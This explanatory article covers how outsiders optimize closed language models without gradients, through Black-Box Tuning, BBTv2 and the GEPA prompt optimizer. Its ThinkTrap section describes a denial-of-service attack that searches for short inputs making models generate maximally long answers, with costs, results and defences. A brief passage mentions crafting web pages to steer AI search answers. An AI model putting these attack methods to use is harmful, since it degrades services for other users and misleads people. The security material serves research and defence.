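# What outsiders can do to closed AI models with gradient-free optimization

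## Closed models, access levels and search without gradients

A closed model is an AI model whose provider keeps the weights private. The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Everyone else reaches the model through an application programming interface (API), which accepts inputs and returns outputs. According to Dobriban (2025), in *Statistical Methods in Generative AI*, commercial providers run the most powerful generative models on their own machines, and other people can only query them. *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026) gives GPT-5, Claude and Gemini-Pro as examples.

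Under this arrangement, outsiders cannot compute the gradient, the usual tool for improving a model or its input. A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each adjustable number, and each slope shows how much a score would change if that number changed slightly. Anyone who holds the weights can compute all the slopes together. Outsiders can still try an input, score the result, alter the input and keep the change if the score improves. This is gradient-free optimization, also called derivative-free, zeroth-order or black-box optimization. It is much older than language models. Evolution strategies, one family of these methods, date back to the 1960s and 1970s.

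### From text to tokens and back

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the user's text into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters. In Dobriban's example, "encoded" might become "en", "code" and "d". A model's vocabulary typically holds 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, according to Barolo's *From Tokens To Agents* (2026). The server then looks up each token's embedding, a list of hundreds to thousands of numbers, in a table learned during training.

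A model also accepts embeddings that match no token in its vocabulary, according to *Prompt Embedding Inputs*, a documentation page for vLLM, which is software that serves language models. A soft prompt is a sequence of embeddings placed before the input. These embeddings need not correspond to any words, so users can't type a soft prompt into a chat window.

The embeddings then pass through the network's layers, which output a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) gives an example with the prompt "The dog chased" and a vocabulary of three tokens. The logits are 2.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "ball" and 0.1 for "car". To turn them into probabilities, the server raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all three, which gives 0.659, 0.242 and 0.099. The logarithm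 of a token's probability is its log-probability, which is about −0.42 for "cat". The server picks one token at random according to their probabilities, feeds its embedding back as the next input and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

Two settings act on this last stage. The temperature divides every logit before the conversion. With the same logits, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "cat" to about 0.86, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to about 0.50. A logit bias adds a set amount to the logits of chosen tokens. A bias of 1.0 on "ball" would make it as probable as "cat", at about 0.47 each. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) adapts a model using only a fixed list of such biases. The method is less expressive than a prompt, but it takes up none of the space a prompt needs.

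### The access levels

What an outsider can do with gradient-free optimization depends on their access level, meaning what they can send to the model and what they can see of it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access into black-box, grey-box and white-box levels. The table follows this scheme but divides the grey-box level in two, because scores and internal quantities serve different purposes in a search.

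| Access level | What the outsider can send | What the outsider can see |
|---|---|---|
| Text only (black-box) | Text prompts | The answer, sometimes with the model's written reasoning |
| Scores (grey-box) | Text, and in some cases a choice of sampling method | Log-probabilities or logits as well |
| Some internals (grey-box) | Text, and in some cases data for fine-tuning | Input embeddings, some activations (the intermediate numbers inside the network), the responses of safety filters |
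| Weights and all internals (white-box) | Changes to internal states, and a custom training objective | All activations, gradients and logits |

The boundaries between access levels are partly a matter of convention. Dobriban gives a modest example of grey-box access, where the provider returns the output and its probability. Charnock and colleagues count as black-box several privileges that ordinary customers lack, such as access to a version of the model without safety training, or permission to switch off the filters around it. White-box access doesn't require a copy of the weights, since an evaluator can work with gradients and activations through a special API while the weights stay on the developer's servers.

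An interface can let customers alter a stage of the computation that they cannot read. For example, a customer may be able to set logit biases but receive only text. Soft prompts are embeddings, so a customer can search for them only if the interface accepts embeddings as input. vLLM disables embedding input by default, and its documentation advises operators to enable it only for trusted users because embeddings of the wrong shape can crash the server.

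Most commercial services accept only text prompts. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that these services should also accept soft prompts. Part of their evidence is a sentiment-classification test on Llama 3 8B, a model with public weights. Soft prompts kept improving as the number of labelled examples grew, while optimized text prompts levelled off early. But the soft prompts were trained with gradients, so the result is an upper bound on what such an interface could offer. Yang and colleagues concede that gradient-free methods generally fall short of it.

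Providers have reasons to be cautious about grey-box access. Charnock and colleagues warn that an outsider may be able to use log-probabilities alone to work out architectural details such as the hidden dimension, which is the length of the lists of numbers that pass between layers. Providers differ in which scores they return, and experiments are needed to find out how much an auditor gains from deeper access.

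### Searching by trial

*The CMA Evolution Strategy* (Hansen, 2016) defines black-box optimization as optimizing a function when the only available information about it is its values at the points already tried. Suppose a searcher wants to minimize the loss (z1 − 3)² + (z2 + 1)² and can submit any pair (z1, z2) to learn its loss, but doesn't know the formula. At (0, 0) the loss is 10. A step to (1, 0) lowers it to 5, so the searcher keeps that step. A step to (1, 1) raises it to 8, so the searcher returns to (1, 0). Trials at (1, −1), (2, −1) and (3, −1) would then give 4, 1 and 0, reaching the minimum in six evaluations, with some luck in the choice of steps.

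With a language model, the coordinates might be the numbers in a soft prompt, and the loss might be the share of test questions that the model gets wrong. How informative the loss can be depends on the access level. If the outsider sees only text, each answer is either right or wrong, and many small improvements don't change the loss. Log-probabilities let the outsider measure smaller changes, such as a rise in the correct token's probability from 0.60 to 0.65, even when the answer stays the same. *Black-Box Tuning for Language-Model-as-a-Service* (Sun, Shao and colleagues, 2022) was an early application of such search to language models. The researchers considered accuracy as a target but found it sparse and less informative, especially with few training examples. Their default loss used the logits.

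A searcher can also use trials to estimate the gradient itself. The recipe, which Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization*, analysed, takes a random direction u and a small distance μ and evaluates the function f at two points:

estimated gradient = [f(x + μu) − f(x)] / μ × u

The fraction measures the slope along u, and multiplying by u turns that slope into a list with one entry per coordinate. A two-sided version compares f(x + μu) with f(x − μu) and divides by 2μ. In the example, the true gradient at (0, 0) is (−6, 2). With μ = 0.1 and u = (1, 1), the two-sided version uses the losses at (0.1, 0.1) and (−0.1, −0.1), which are 9.62 and 10.42. The slope is −4 and the estimate is (−4, −4), which has the wrong sign in its second entry. The direction (1, −1) gives a slope of −8 and an estimate of (−8, 8), which is also inaccurate. The average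 of the two estimates is (−6, 2), exactly the gradient. A step in the opposite direction, to (0.6, −0.2), lowers the loss from 10 to 6.4.

This recipe is sensitive to noise because dividing by a small μ magnifies any random error in the two scores. If each score in the example had an independent error of typical size 0.1, a one-sided slope would have an error of about 1.4. Duchi and colleagues assume that both evaluations share the same random draw, which cancels much of the noise. An API customer can use the same test question for both calls but may not be able to control the random choice of tokens.

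### CMA-ES

CMA-ES, short for Covariance Matrix Adaptation Evolution Strategy, does without slopes altogether. de Nobel, Vermetten and colleagues (2026), in *The Modular CMA-ES*, describe it as one of the most widely used algorithms for black-box problems with continuous variables. It maintains a normal distribution over candidate solutions, a cloud of points with a centre (the mean), an overall width (the step size) and a shape (the covariance matrix). Each round has four steps:

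1. Sample a set of candidates from the distribution.
2. Rank them by their loss.
3. Move the mean to a weighted average of the better candidates, usually the best half, with more weight on the best.
4. Reshape the spread, so that the next samples fall more often in directions that have recently brought improvement.

Suppose a round of sampling around (0, 0) yields the candidates (1, 0), (0, −1), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), with losses of 5, 9, 13 and 17. The equal-weight average of the best two is (0.5, −0.5), which has a loss of 6.5. If the mean keeps moving along that diagonal in later rounds, the algorithm stretches the cloud of candidates along it and lengthens the steps. If successive moves cancel out, it shortens the steps.

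Hansen stresses that these updates depend only on the ranking of the candidates, not on the size of the differences between them. An outsider can therefore use any rule that orders the candidates correctly, even if it doesn't produce a calibrated score. If all the candidates tie, however, the ranking provides no information.

### Why the number of trials grows

With two coordinates, two directions were enough to recover the gradient. With d coordinates, each estimate mixes the slopes of all d, and a random direction captures on average only 1/d of the gradient's squared length. Liu, Lang and colleagues (2026) state in *Position* that the variance of the estimate therefore grows in proportion to d. Averaging over several directions reduces the variance, but each direction requires extra evaluations. Measuring one coordinate at a time avoids the mixing but takes about d evaluations per gradient.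 Sun and colleagues worked with soft prompts of 50 embeddings of 1,024 numbers each, or 51,200 coordinates, so measuring a gradient this way would take more than 51,000 evaluations before the search's first step.

Duchi and colleagues worked out how much slower the search is without gradients for convex functions, which have a single valley. For a function of d variables, the error after k steps shrinks in proportion to 1/√k with true gradients and √d/√k with paired evaluations, so the searcher needs about d times as many steps to reach the same error. They also proved that no method using such evaluations can improve on this rate by more than a constant or, in some cases, a logarithmic factor. The loss of a language model is not convex, so the theorem gives only a rough idea of how much slower the search would be.

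CMA-ES has a difficulty of its own in high dimensions, since its covariance matrix holds n(n + 1)/2 separate numbers for n coordinates: 3 for two coordinates, 125,250 for 500. Hansen's rule of thumb for the time that the main update needs to learn them is n² rounds divided by the effective number of selected candidates. For 500 coordinates and 20 candidates a round, that comes to roughly 50,000 rounds. (A second update, which tracks the path of the mean, learns much faster when one direction dominates.)

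The common remedy is to search a smaller space by fixing a limited number of directions in advance and varying the input only along those. *FOZO* (2026) cites results in which the number of queries grows linearly with the intrinsic dimension (roughly the number of directions that matter) and only logarithmically with the full number of coordinates. The search can succeed only if the smaller space contains a good solution.

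### The query budget

A query budget is the number of calls to the target model that a search or audit may use. Sun and colleagues allowed 8,000 calls per search, or 400 rounds of 20 candidates. By Hansen's rule, that is too few to learn much of the covariance matrix in their 500-dimensional search space, so most of the progress has to come from moving the mean and adjusting the step size.

If each call uses 500 tokens, a search of 8,000 calls uses 4 million tokens and costs only 8 dollars at an illustrative price of 2 dollars per million. The number of candidates this covers depends on how much one call can do. Sun and colleagues assumed an interface that scores a whole batch of texts in one call. If each call handles a single test question and the searcher scores every candidate on 16 questions, 8,000 calls are enough to test only 500 candidates.

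A search can fail even when calls are cheap. *Prime Once, then Reprogram Locally* (2026), a study that includes image-recognition services, describes gradient-free adaptation of closed models as slow, often unstable and requiring many calls. It adds that newer models such as GPT-4o can be less sensitive to the small input changes the method relies on. A paired evaluation estimates the slope from the difference between f(x + μu) and f(x), so if the two are equal, the estimate is zero and the calls don't show which way to change the input.

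### Three aims

An outsider may want to change what the model does in their own session, change what it tells other people, or learn about it, none of which alters the weights.

A company that searches for a better prompt for sorting its customers' letters changes the model's behaviour in its own session, as does someone who searches for an input that gets past the safeguards. The model itself stays the same, so the effect lasts only while the input is included in each request, and customers who send other prompts are unaffected. By contrast, providers that sell fine-tuning train an adapted version of the model on the customer's data.

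To influence what the model tells other people, an outsider has to write or edit material that will enter those people's sessions, such as a web page that an AI search engine may retrieve. The outsider scores each variant of the material by asking the questions those people would ask and reading the answers.

Outsiders can query a closed model to learn about it. An auditor may want to know whether it has a hidden tendency, a customer whether it is the model the provider names, and a competitor how large it is. Outsiders can also use queries for distillation, which trains a different model on the closed model's outputs. *Prime Once, then Reprogram Locally* takes a related approach. A single pass of queries to the service trains a small layer on top of a local model, and all further adaptation happens on the local model. This cut the number of API calls by more than 99.99 percent compared with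 continued gradient-free search and left the service's own model unchanged.

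## Black-Box Tuning: searching in the space of embeddings

Black-Box Tuning, which Sun and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2022, is the founding experiment in gradient-free search over a language model's embeddings. The researchers had closed services such as GPT-3 in mind, but they ran the experiment on RoBERTa-large, a 355-million-parameter model with public weights, using a single graphics card. They treated the model as closed by giving the search access only to its outputs.

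The experiment is dated because it used RoBERTa, which fills in blanks instead of writing answers and is much smaller than current commercial models. But later work adopted its method, and its requirements show what an outsider would need from a provider to repeat it.

### From 500 numbers to a soft prompt

Sun and colleagues first turned each task into a fill-in-the-blank problem. After a film review, for example, they added "It was" and a blank, and compared the model's logits for the label words "great" and "bad" there. They calculated the probability of the correct word among the label words only, and used the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of that probability. If the probability rises from 0.60 to 0.65, the loss falls from 0.51 to 0.43.

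The soft prompt in front of the review had 50 embeddings, or 51,200 numbers, which is too many for CMA-ES. The researchers therefore let the search choose a list z of only 500 numbers, each between −5 and 5, and computed the soft prompt from it:

soft prompt = Az + p0

Here p0 is a starting prompt made of the embeddings of 50 tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary. A is a matrix with 51,200 rows and 500 columns, which the researchers filled with random numbers once and never changed.

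For example, suppose the prompt has three numbers and z has two, the rows of A are (1, 0), (2, 1) and (−1, 3), and p0 is (0.5, 0, 1). For z = (2, −1), Az is (2, 3, −5) and the prompt is (2.5, 3, −4). Raising the first entry of z by 1 adds (1, 2, −1) to the prompt, so changing one entry of z can change all three numbers in the prompt. The search can reach only the prompts on one plane through p0. In the real experiment, the plane has 500 dimensions in a space of 51,200.

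### Why 500 dimensions can be enough

The reason to expect a good prompt within a small, randomly chosen subspace is a finding about intrinsic dimension, the smallest number of adjustable parameters with which a search can reach a satisfactory solution. Researchers measure it by training only within a random subspace, which they enlarge until performance comes close to that of unrestricted training.

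Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, found that fine-tuning can work within a very small subspace of a model's parameters. By adjusting 200 numbers, which a random projection spread over all of RoBERTa's parameters, they reached 90 percent of full fine-tuning's performance on MRPC, which tests whether two sentences are paraphrases. They also found that larger models tend to have a lower intrinsic dimension after the same number of pre-training updates.

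Geometry makes it less surprising that a random subspace can contain good prompts. A random plane in a room will almost certainly miss any particular point, but it will cross almost any infinitely long line. Similarly, whether a random subspace contains a good prompt depends on how many good prompts there are and how they are arranged. If good prompts had to satisfy 200 independent linear conditions in a space of 51,200 dimensions, they would form a flat set of 51,000 dimensions, and a random 500-dimensional subspace would almost always meet it. This is only an intuition, because real solution sets are curved and the search range is bounded.

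Aghajanyan and colleagues measured the intrinsic dimension of adjusting a model's weights, but Black-Box Tuning adjusts a prompt, so Sun and colleagues had to find a workable subspace size by trial. With 100 dimensions, the subspace often held no good solution, and with 1,000, the prompts tended to do worse on new examples. The best size was 200 for SST-2, a set of film reviews, and 500 for AG's News, a set of news items to sort by topic.

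### What 8,000 calls amount to

Each of the 8,000 calls (400 rounds of 20 candidates) tested one candidate prompt on the whole training set, which had 16 labelled examples per class. A two-class task therefore had 32 training examples, and the full search required 8,000 × 32 = 256,000 example evaluations.

If a provider billed by the token, the charge would depend on how many examples were processed rather than how many calls were made. The SST-2 texts were at most 47 tokens long, and the soft prompt added 50 positions, so a full search would process up to about 25 million tokens. At the illustrative price used earlier, 2 dollars per million tokens, training this film-review classifier would cost up to about 50 dollars. On the researchers' own graphics card, the SST-2 search took about 10 minutes, roughly as long as fine-tuning the whole model.

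Tasks with many classes require scoring far more examples. DBPedia, which sorts texts into 14 topics, has 224 training examples at 16 per class. The search did not converge on it within 8,000 calls, and according to *BBTv2* (2022), a follow-up from the same line of work, the original result used 20,000. At 224 examples per call, that is nearly 4.5 million scored examples.

Sending the whole training set each time meant that the same prompt always received the same loss, so CMA-ES could rank the candidates without noise from the choice of examples.

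### Testing the headline result

Sun and colleagues reported that Black-Box Tuning averaged 83.90 over seven tasks, beating both gradient-based prompt tuning (74.42) and fine-tuning of the entire model (78.88). It would be remarkable if a gradient-free search over 500 numbers did better than gradient training of 355 million parameters.

Much of the result depends on where the search began. On three of the seven tasks, p0 was a prompt that the researchers had already trained with gradients on MNLI, rather than a random set of token embeddings. MNLI is a large public dataset for natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Two of the three tasks, SNLI and RTE, are also inference tasks, and the third, MRPC, is a closely related paraphrase test. The table separates these three from the other four, which cover sentiment and topic. The figures are averages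 of accuracy, except that MRPC is measured by its F1 score, which combines precision and recall.

| Method | Four sentiment and topic tasks | Three sentence-pair tasks | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written prompt, no training | 71.9 | 50.0 | 62.56 |
| Gradient prompt tuning, random start | 75.5 | 47.5 | 63.46 |
| Gradient prompt tuning, pre-trained start on the three | 75.5 | 73.1 | 74.42 |
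| Full fine-tuning | 90.4 | 63.5 | 78.88 |
| Black-Box Tuning, random start | 87.6 | 53.6 | 73.01 |
| Black-Box Tuning, pre-trained start on the three | 87.6 | 79.0 | 83.90 |

Without the pre-trained prompt, Black-Box Tuning falls almost six points behind full fine-tuning. On the four tasks where it never used that prompt, it trails by nearly three points on average and wins only on SST-2, by 89.56 to 85.39. Of these four, DBPedia has the largest gap, with fine-tuning at 97.98 and Black-Box Tuning at 87.80, even with the enlarged budget. With the standard 8,000 calls, Black-Box Tuning reached only 79.99 on DBPedia, which would lower the headline average to about 82.8.

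The comparison on the three sentence-pair tasks is also uneven, because the pre-trained prompt carried information from MNLI, while the fine-tuned model had only the few training examples of each task. A fairer baseline would have been a model fine-tuned on MNLI first. An outsider with a closed model also could not have made the pre-trained prompt, since that required gradients through the model. *BBTv2* acknowledges that the original method still partly depended on gradients where it surpassed fine-tuning.

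The advantage over gradient prompt tuning is harder to attribute to the setup, because both methods had the same prompt length and the same starting prompts on the three tasks. Sun and colleagues suspect that gradient descent overfits the small training sets, while CMA-ES explores more widely. But the gradient baseline was weak, scoring 61.02 on Yelp reviews, far below the 89.65 of the untrained hand-written prompt. It also adjusted all 51,200 numbers, so the two methods differed in both search space and optimizer. When the researchers gave both optimizers the same small subspace, CMA-ES was still more efficient and stable, although the gradient method could match it in 1,000 dimensions with a suitable learning rate. With 64 examples per class, gradient descent in the full space progressed faster and did slightly better on the news task.

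The abstract's claim of a win over "GPT-3's in-context learning" is easy to misread. The phrase refers to placing worked examples in the prompt, the technique that GPT-3 made popular, but the researchers ran it on RoBERTa, not on GPT-3. RoBERTa was poorly suited to the technique and averaged 59.36 with it, less than with the hand-written prompt and no examples.

A narrower result still holds. Starting from random tokens and using no gradients at any stage, the search reached an average of 73.01, compared with 62.56 for the hand-written prompt.

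### Prompts at every layer

*BBTv2* aimed to match fine-tuning without the pre-trained prompt. It inserts soft prompts at every layer of the network, not only at the input. RoBERTa-large has 24 layers, so the number of prompt values grows to about 1.2 million. In preliminary tests, enlarging the random matrix to cover all of them did not work.

The solution was to treat the prompt at each layer as a separate problem, with its own random matrix, 500 numbers and CMA-ES search. This relies on the fact that each layer in a modern language model adds its result to what it received, so the final state is the original input plus one contribution per layer. The method runs one round of search at each layer, from the first to the top, before starting again. The separation is only approximate, because a change at a low layer also alters what the higher layers receive.

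The budget stayed at 8,000 calls, or 400 rounds, which gave each of the 24 layers about 17 rounds. The average over the seven tasks still rose to 79.01 without any pre-trained prompt, compared with 71.90 for the original method at the same budget. Most of the gain came from DBPedia and the harder sentence-pair tasks. Full fine-tuning averaged 78.88 and was ahead on four of the seven tasks. This is a tie, since scores on single tasks varied by several points between training samples.

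The same work extended the search to four models that generate text: GPT-2, BART, T5 and CPM-2, a Chinese model with 11 billion parameters. GPT-2's accuracy on SST-2 was 83.72 with layered prompts, up from 75.53 with input-only prompts. On a Chinese sentiment task, CPM-2 scored 86.4 with layered prompts and 86.1 with full fine-tuning. Gradient-free prompts seemed to work better on larger models. With T5 on AG's News, they scored below gradient-based prompts at 60 million and 220 million parameters but above them at 740 million and 3 billion. This fits the finding that larger models have a lower intrinsic dimension, though the comparison covers only one task with 16 examples per class.

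All of these tests used generative models as classifiers that chose among a few label words. *BBTv2* describes longer generation as under-explored and noise as an obstacle. When the training set is too large for one batch, each call scores a different sample of examples, so the ranking of candidates becomes less reliable. Free-form answers would add the randomness of token sampling and the difficulty of grading text.

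Later researchers extended the idea in two directions. *Derivative-Free Optimization for Low-Rank Adaptation in Large Language Models* (2024) applies gradient-free search to small add-on matrices inside the model, which requires even deeper access than soft prompts do. *Make Prompt-based Black-Box Tuning Colorful* (2023) keeps soft prompts but also describes successors that search over discrete, readable prompts, which require only a text box.

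### What the method demands of an interface

To run Black-Box Tuning, an outsider has to send embeddings to the model and receive logits, but only for the label words. For SST-2, Sun and colleagues estimated that each call would download a quarter of a kilobyte.

The paper's upload estimate of 6 kilobytes assumes more cooperation from the provider. About 4 kilobytes are for the training texts and about 2 are for the 500 numbers of z, so the server would have to store the matrix A and multiply it by z. A customer who sent the finished soft prompt instead would upload 51,200 numbers each time, or about 205 kilobytes at four bytes per number, and about 1.6 gigabytes over a whole search.

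The method also needs some knowledge of the model's embedding table, because the starting prompt consists of token embeddings and the random matrix A has to produce values of the right size. Sun and colleagues found that drawing A from a uniform distribution worked and drawing it from the usual normal distribution did not. *BBTv2* traced this to scale, since the normal distribution gave prompts that could not cover the range of RoBERTa's word embeddings. It set the scale with a formula based on the measured spread of the embeddings and, for higher layers, of the model's internal states. *BBTv2* acknowledges that using these measurements may make the name "black-box tuning" controversial, but argues that embeddings and internal states count as outputs of the model. Under the access levels set out earlier, a customer who could see them would have grey-box access.

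No large closed provider meets the first requirement. OpenAI's *Create a model response*, the reference page for the interface that serves GPT-6.2 Astra, says customers can send text, images or files. Anthropic's *Create a Message*, which covers Claude Opus 5.5, describes text and image content. Google Cloud's *Generate content with the Gemini API* lists fields for text, media data and files. None of the three lists embeddings among its inputs. The layered method is further out of reach because a provider would have to accept new values in the middle of the network.

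Software for models with public weights is more open to embeddings as input. vLLM accepts them through both of its main text interfaces if the operator enables the feature, and in the chat interface a user can mix them with ordinary text in one message. NVIDIA's *Prompt Embeddings* describes the same feature in NIM, the company's packaged software for running models, where it works only with vLLM as the engine. AWS's *Prompt embeddings on Neuron* covers the feature in vLLM on Amazon's own AI chips.

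These companies added embedding input for purposes other than gradient-free search. NVIDIA presents it mainly as a way to keep the wording of sensitive prompts off the server, and AWS presents it as a way to pass on embeddings that another system has already computed. NVIDIA also requires the user to have the model's embedding layer or a compatible one. Embedding input is therefore mostly available for models with public weights, and anyone with enough hardware can compute gradients for those models and has little need for CMA-ES. The method is still useful to someone who rents access to such a model and cannot run it themselves, provided the operator trusts them with embedding input.

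### Images as an almost continuous input

Closed models do accept images, which resemble embeddings in that a user can change them by small amounts. An image is a grid of numbers, usually three per pixel with 256 possible levels each, and a user can adjust any of them slightly. Text can't be changed this gradually because there is nothing between one token and the next. A colour image of 130 by 130 pixels holds 50,700 numbers, about as many as the soft prompt in Black-Box Tuning. Anthropic has long accepted images in common formats such as PNG and JPEG.

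CLIP, a model with public weights that matches pictures to captions, shows most clearly how a change in the pixels reaches a model. Its image encoder cuts the picture into patches and takes weighted sums of the pixel values in each patch, which gives a list of numbers called an embedding. Changing a pixel slightly therefore changes the embedding slightly. In principle, an outsider could search over pixels much as Sun and colleagues searched over soft prompts, by fixing a few hundred random patterns and varying how strongly each appears in the picture.

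The analogy is limited because a soft prompt can take any value, while pixel values are bounded and can produce only the embeddings that the encoder can make from an image. If a provider shrinks or compresses images, small changes may be lost before the model receives them.

The closest test did not settle whether such a search would work on a closed service. In *Black-box Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Model as a Service*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2023) extended Black-Box Tuning to CLIP. They used evolutionary search over 1,000 numbers, which two random matrices turned into five soft prompt embeddings for the text encoder and eight for the image encoder. On nine image-classification datasets, with 16 training examples per class, they reported better results than hand-written prompts and two gradient-based methods. But they placed the image prompts inside the encoder, after the patches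 of the picture, and a customer who can only upload a picture cannot insert embeddings there.

### ThinkTrap: an embedding search that sends only text

An attacker can still use an embedding search against a closed service by keeping the embeddings on their own side and sending only text. *ThinkTrap* (Li, Wang et al., 2025) used this approach for a denial-of-service attack, which aims to make a service unavailable to other people. Longer answers take more computation, so the attack searched for short inputs that would make a model write for as long as possible, using only the length of the answer as feedback.

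They tested eight models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and an OpenAI model they call GPT-o4, and counted an answer of 4,096 tokens as a success. A search budget of 10,000 tokens was enough for four of them, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. The others needed up to 100,000. At mid-2025 prices, the search cost about 10 cents for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44 cents for GPT-o4. The method generally produced longer answers than four earlier attacks with the same budget, except on the small model Llama 3.2 at the lowest budgets.

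These budgets are much smaller than the 8,000 calls Black-Box Tuning used. Ten thousand tokens cover only two full-length answers, or about a dozen of 800 tokens. That gives CMA-ES few evaluations for finding which directions help, and none of the four comparison methods was a purely random search over the same embeddings. It is therefore unclear how much of the success came from the optimization and how much from the kind of text the method produces.

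*ThinkTrap* reports stress tests that all ran on the researchers' own university servers. The researchers made only limited trial queries to commercial services, although the abstract mentions these services and a fall in throughput to 1 percent of normal close together. In one stress test, a model with 8 billion parameters ran on four older consumer graphics cards and received ten of the inputs a minute. After about 80 inputs, the cards ran out of memory and many requests failed. A large provider has far more hardware, and the researchers did not measure the effect of the same rate there.

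The inputs also transferred poorly. Those found for one DeepSeek model built on Llama mostly drew fewer than 800 tokens from other Llama models and unrelated models such as Gemini 2.0. They worked much better on models fine-tuned on the same DeepSeek data, so Li and colleagues suspected that the weakness arises in that stage of training. An attacker would usually have to pay for a new search for each model, but at these prices that is a weak deterrent.

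Li and colleagues tried several defences. A filter for repeated phrases gave little protection because the long answers repeated the same ideas in different words. Capping answers at 128 tokens kept the small server stable, but a cap of 256 did not, and few customers would accept either limit. The most effective defence was a scheduler that gives each request a fixed allowance of tokens, then pauses it and sends it to the back of the queue. This kept the service running when a single user attacked it, but it slowed answers to legitimate long requests, and the researchers expect congestion if several attackers act together. They reported the weakness to all the providers on October 10, 2025.

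## Prompt optimizers: adapting a closed model through text alone

Customers who can only send text to a closed model can still search for better wording. A prompt optimizer is a program that rewrites an instruction, tests each version on examples with known answers and keeps the versions that score best. The customer is using a paid service in the ordinary way, sending prompts and reading answers to find a better instruction for their own work.

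The hard part is proposing the next version of the prompt, because wording can't be varied in small steps as embeddings can. Most optimizers therefore have a language model write the candidates. *RLPE* (Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar, 2026) reports that early tools sampled many instructions and kept the highest-scoring ones, while newer tools show the writing model where the current prompt failed.

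GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025), is one of the newer prompt optimizers, and many 2026 papers use it as their baseline. While CMA-ES uses only the ranking of the candidates, GEPA also uses the text each trial produces, such as the model's reasoning or a compiler's error message, so a single failure can suggest a specific correction.

### The loop

The customer supplies a starting prompt, a set of examples, a scoring rule and a budget. GEPA splits the examples into a feedback set, from which it learns, and a selection set, on which it compares prompts. It scores the starting prompt on the whole selection set and then repeats five steps:

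1. Choose a prompt from the pool.
2. Run it on a small batch from the feedback set, and record the model's reasoning and answers with their scores and any written feedback.
3. Show this record to a language model, which works out what went wrong and rewrites the prompt.
4. Run the new prompt on the same batch, and discard it unless it scores higher than the old one.
5. Score a surviving prompt on the whole selection set and add it to the pool.

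When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average score on the selection set. If a system contains several prompts, GEPA rewrites one of them each round and can also merge the best versions from different lines of descent.

The "Pareto" in the name refers to step 1. GEPA finds the prompts with the best score so far on each selection example. It excludes any prompt that another one matches on every example and beats on at least one, then picks at random from the rest, favouring those with the best score on more examples. On four tasks with the open model Qwen3 8B, this rule gave an average gain of 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 when the search always rewrote the current best prompt.

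### Two rounds on customer complaints

In this invented example, a shop wants a model to sort complaints into billing, delivery and product fault. Prompt A is only "Sort this complaint into billing, delivery or product fault." With this prompt, the model correctly sorts numbers 1 to 6 in a selection set of ten complaints, an accuracy of 60 percent.

In the first round, GEPA runs prompt A on three complaints from the feedback set, and the model classifies one correctly. The other two are about items that arrived broken, which the model filed under delivery because the customers mentioned the courier. The rewriting model then writes prompt B, which adds "Put broken or missing goods under product fault, even if the message mentions the courier." With B, the model gets all three right, so GEPA scores B on the selection set, where the model gets complaints 1 to 4 and 7 to 9 right, for a score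 of 70 percent. The new rule corrects the errors on broken goods but makes the model misfile complaints 5 and 6, which are about parcels that never arrived.

GEPA keeps A because only A gets complaints 5 and 6 right. A search that followed only the best prompt would now abandon it. A has the best score on seven complaints and B on eight, counting ties, including complaint 10, which both get wrong. GEPA therefore picks A for the next round with probability 7/15.

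Suppose it does. Of three new complaints, A misfiles two, one about a broken kettle and one about an unpaid refund. The rewriting model then produces prompt C, which adds "An item that arrives broken is a product fault, a parcel that does not arrive is a delivery problem, and an unpaid refund is a billing problem." C files all three correctly. On the selection set, it gets complaints 1 to 7 and 10 right, a score of 80 percent. If the budget ends here, GEPA returns C, which was developed from A, the weaker prompt.

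The two rounds took two rewriting calls and 42 runs of the sorting task, 30 of them on the selection set. Real searches also use most of their runs on the selection set, and Agrawal and colleagues suggest making it smaller to save runs.

### What GEPA achieved

Agrawal and colleagues tested GEPA on six benchmarks: answering questions that require several documents (HotpotQA), following instructions precisely (IFBench), checking claims against retrieved documents (HoVer), delegating queries without exposing private information (PUPA), and solving two sets of mathematics problems. They used one closed model, GPT-4.1 Mini, and one open model, Qwen3 8B. They also trained Qwen with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that changes the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely, using 24,000 runs per task.

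| Benchmark | GPT-4.1 Mini, start | GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA | Qwen3 8B, start | Qwen3 8B, GRPO | Qwen3 8B, GEPA | GEPA's runs on Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 38.0 | 69.0 | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench | 47.8 | 52.7 | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer | 46.3 | 51.7 | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA | 78.6 | 94.5 | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME-2025 | 49.3 | 59.3 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
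| LiveBench-Math | 58.2 | 64.1 | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 53.0 | 65.2 | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

On GPT-4.1 Mini, the average gain of 12.2 points was about twice that of two earlier optimizers, TextGrad (6.1) and MIPROv2 (5.6). HotpotQA accounted for more than two-fifths of the total gain, and the average without it is 8.4 points. AIME-2025 has only 30 problems, so a 10-point gain there means three more correct answers.

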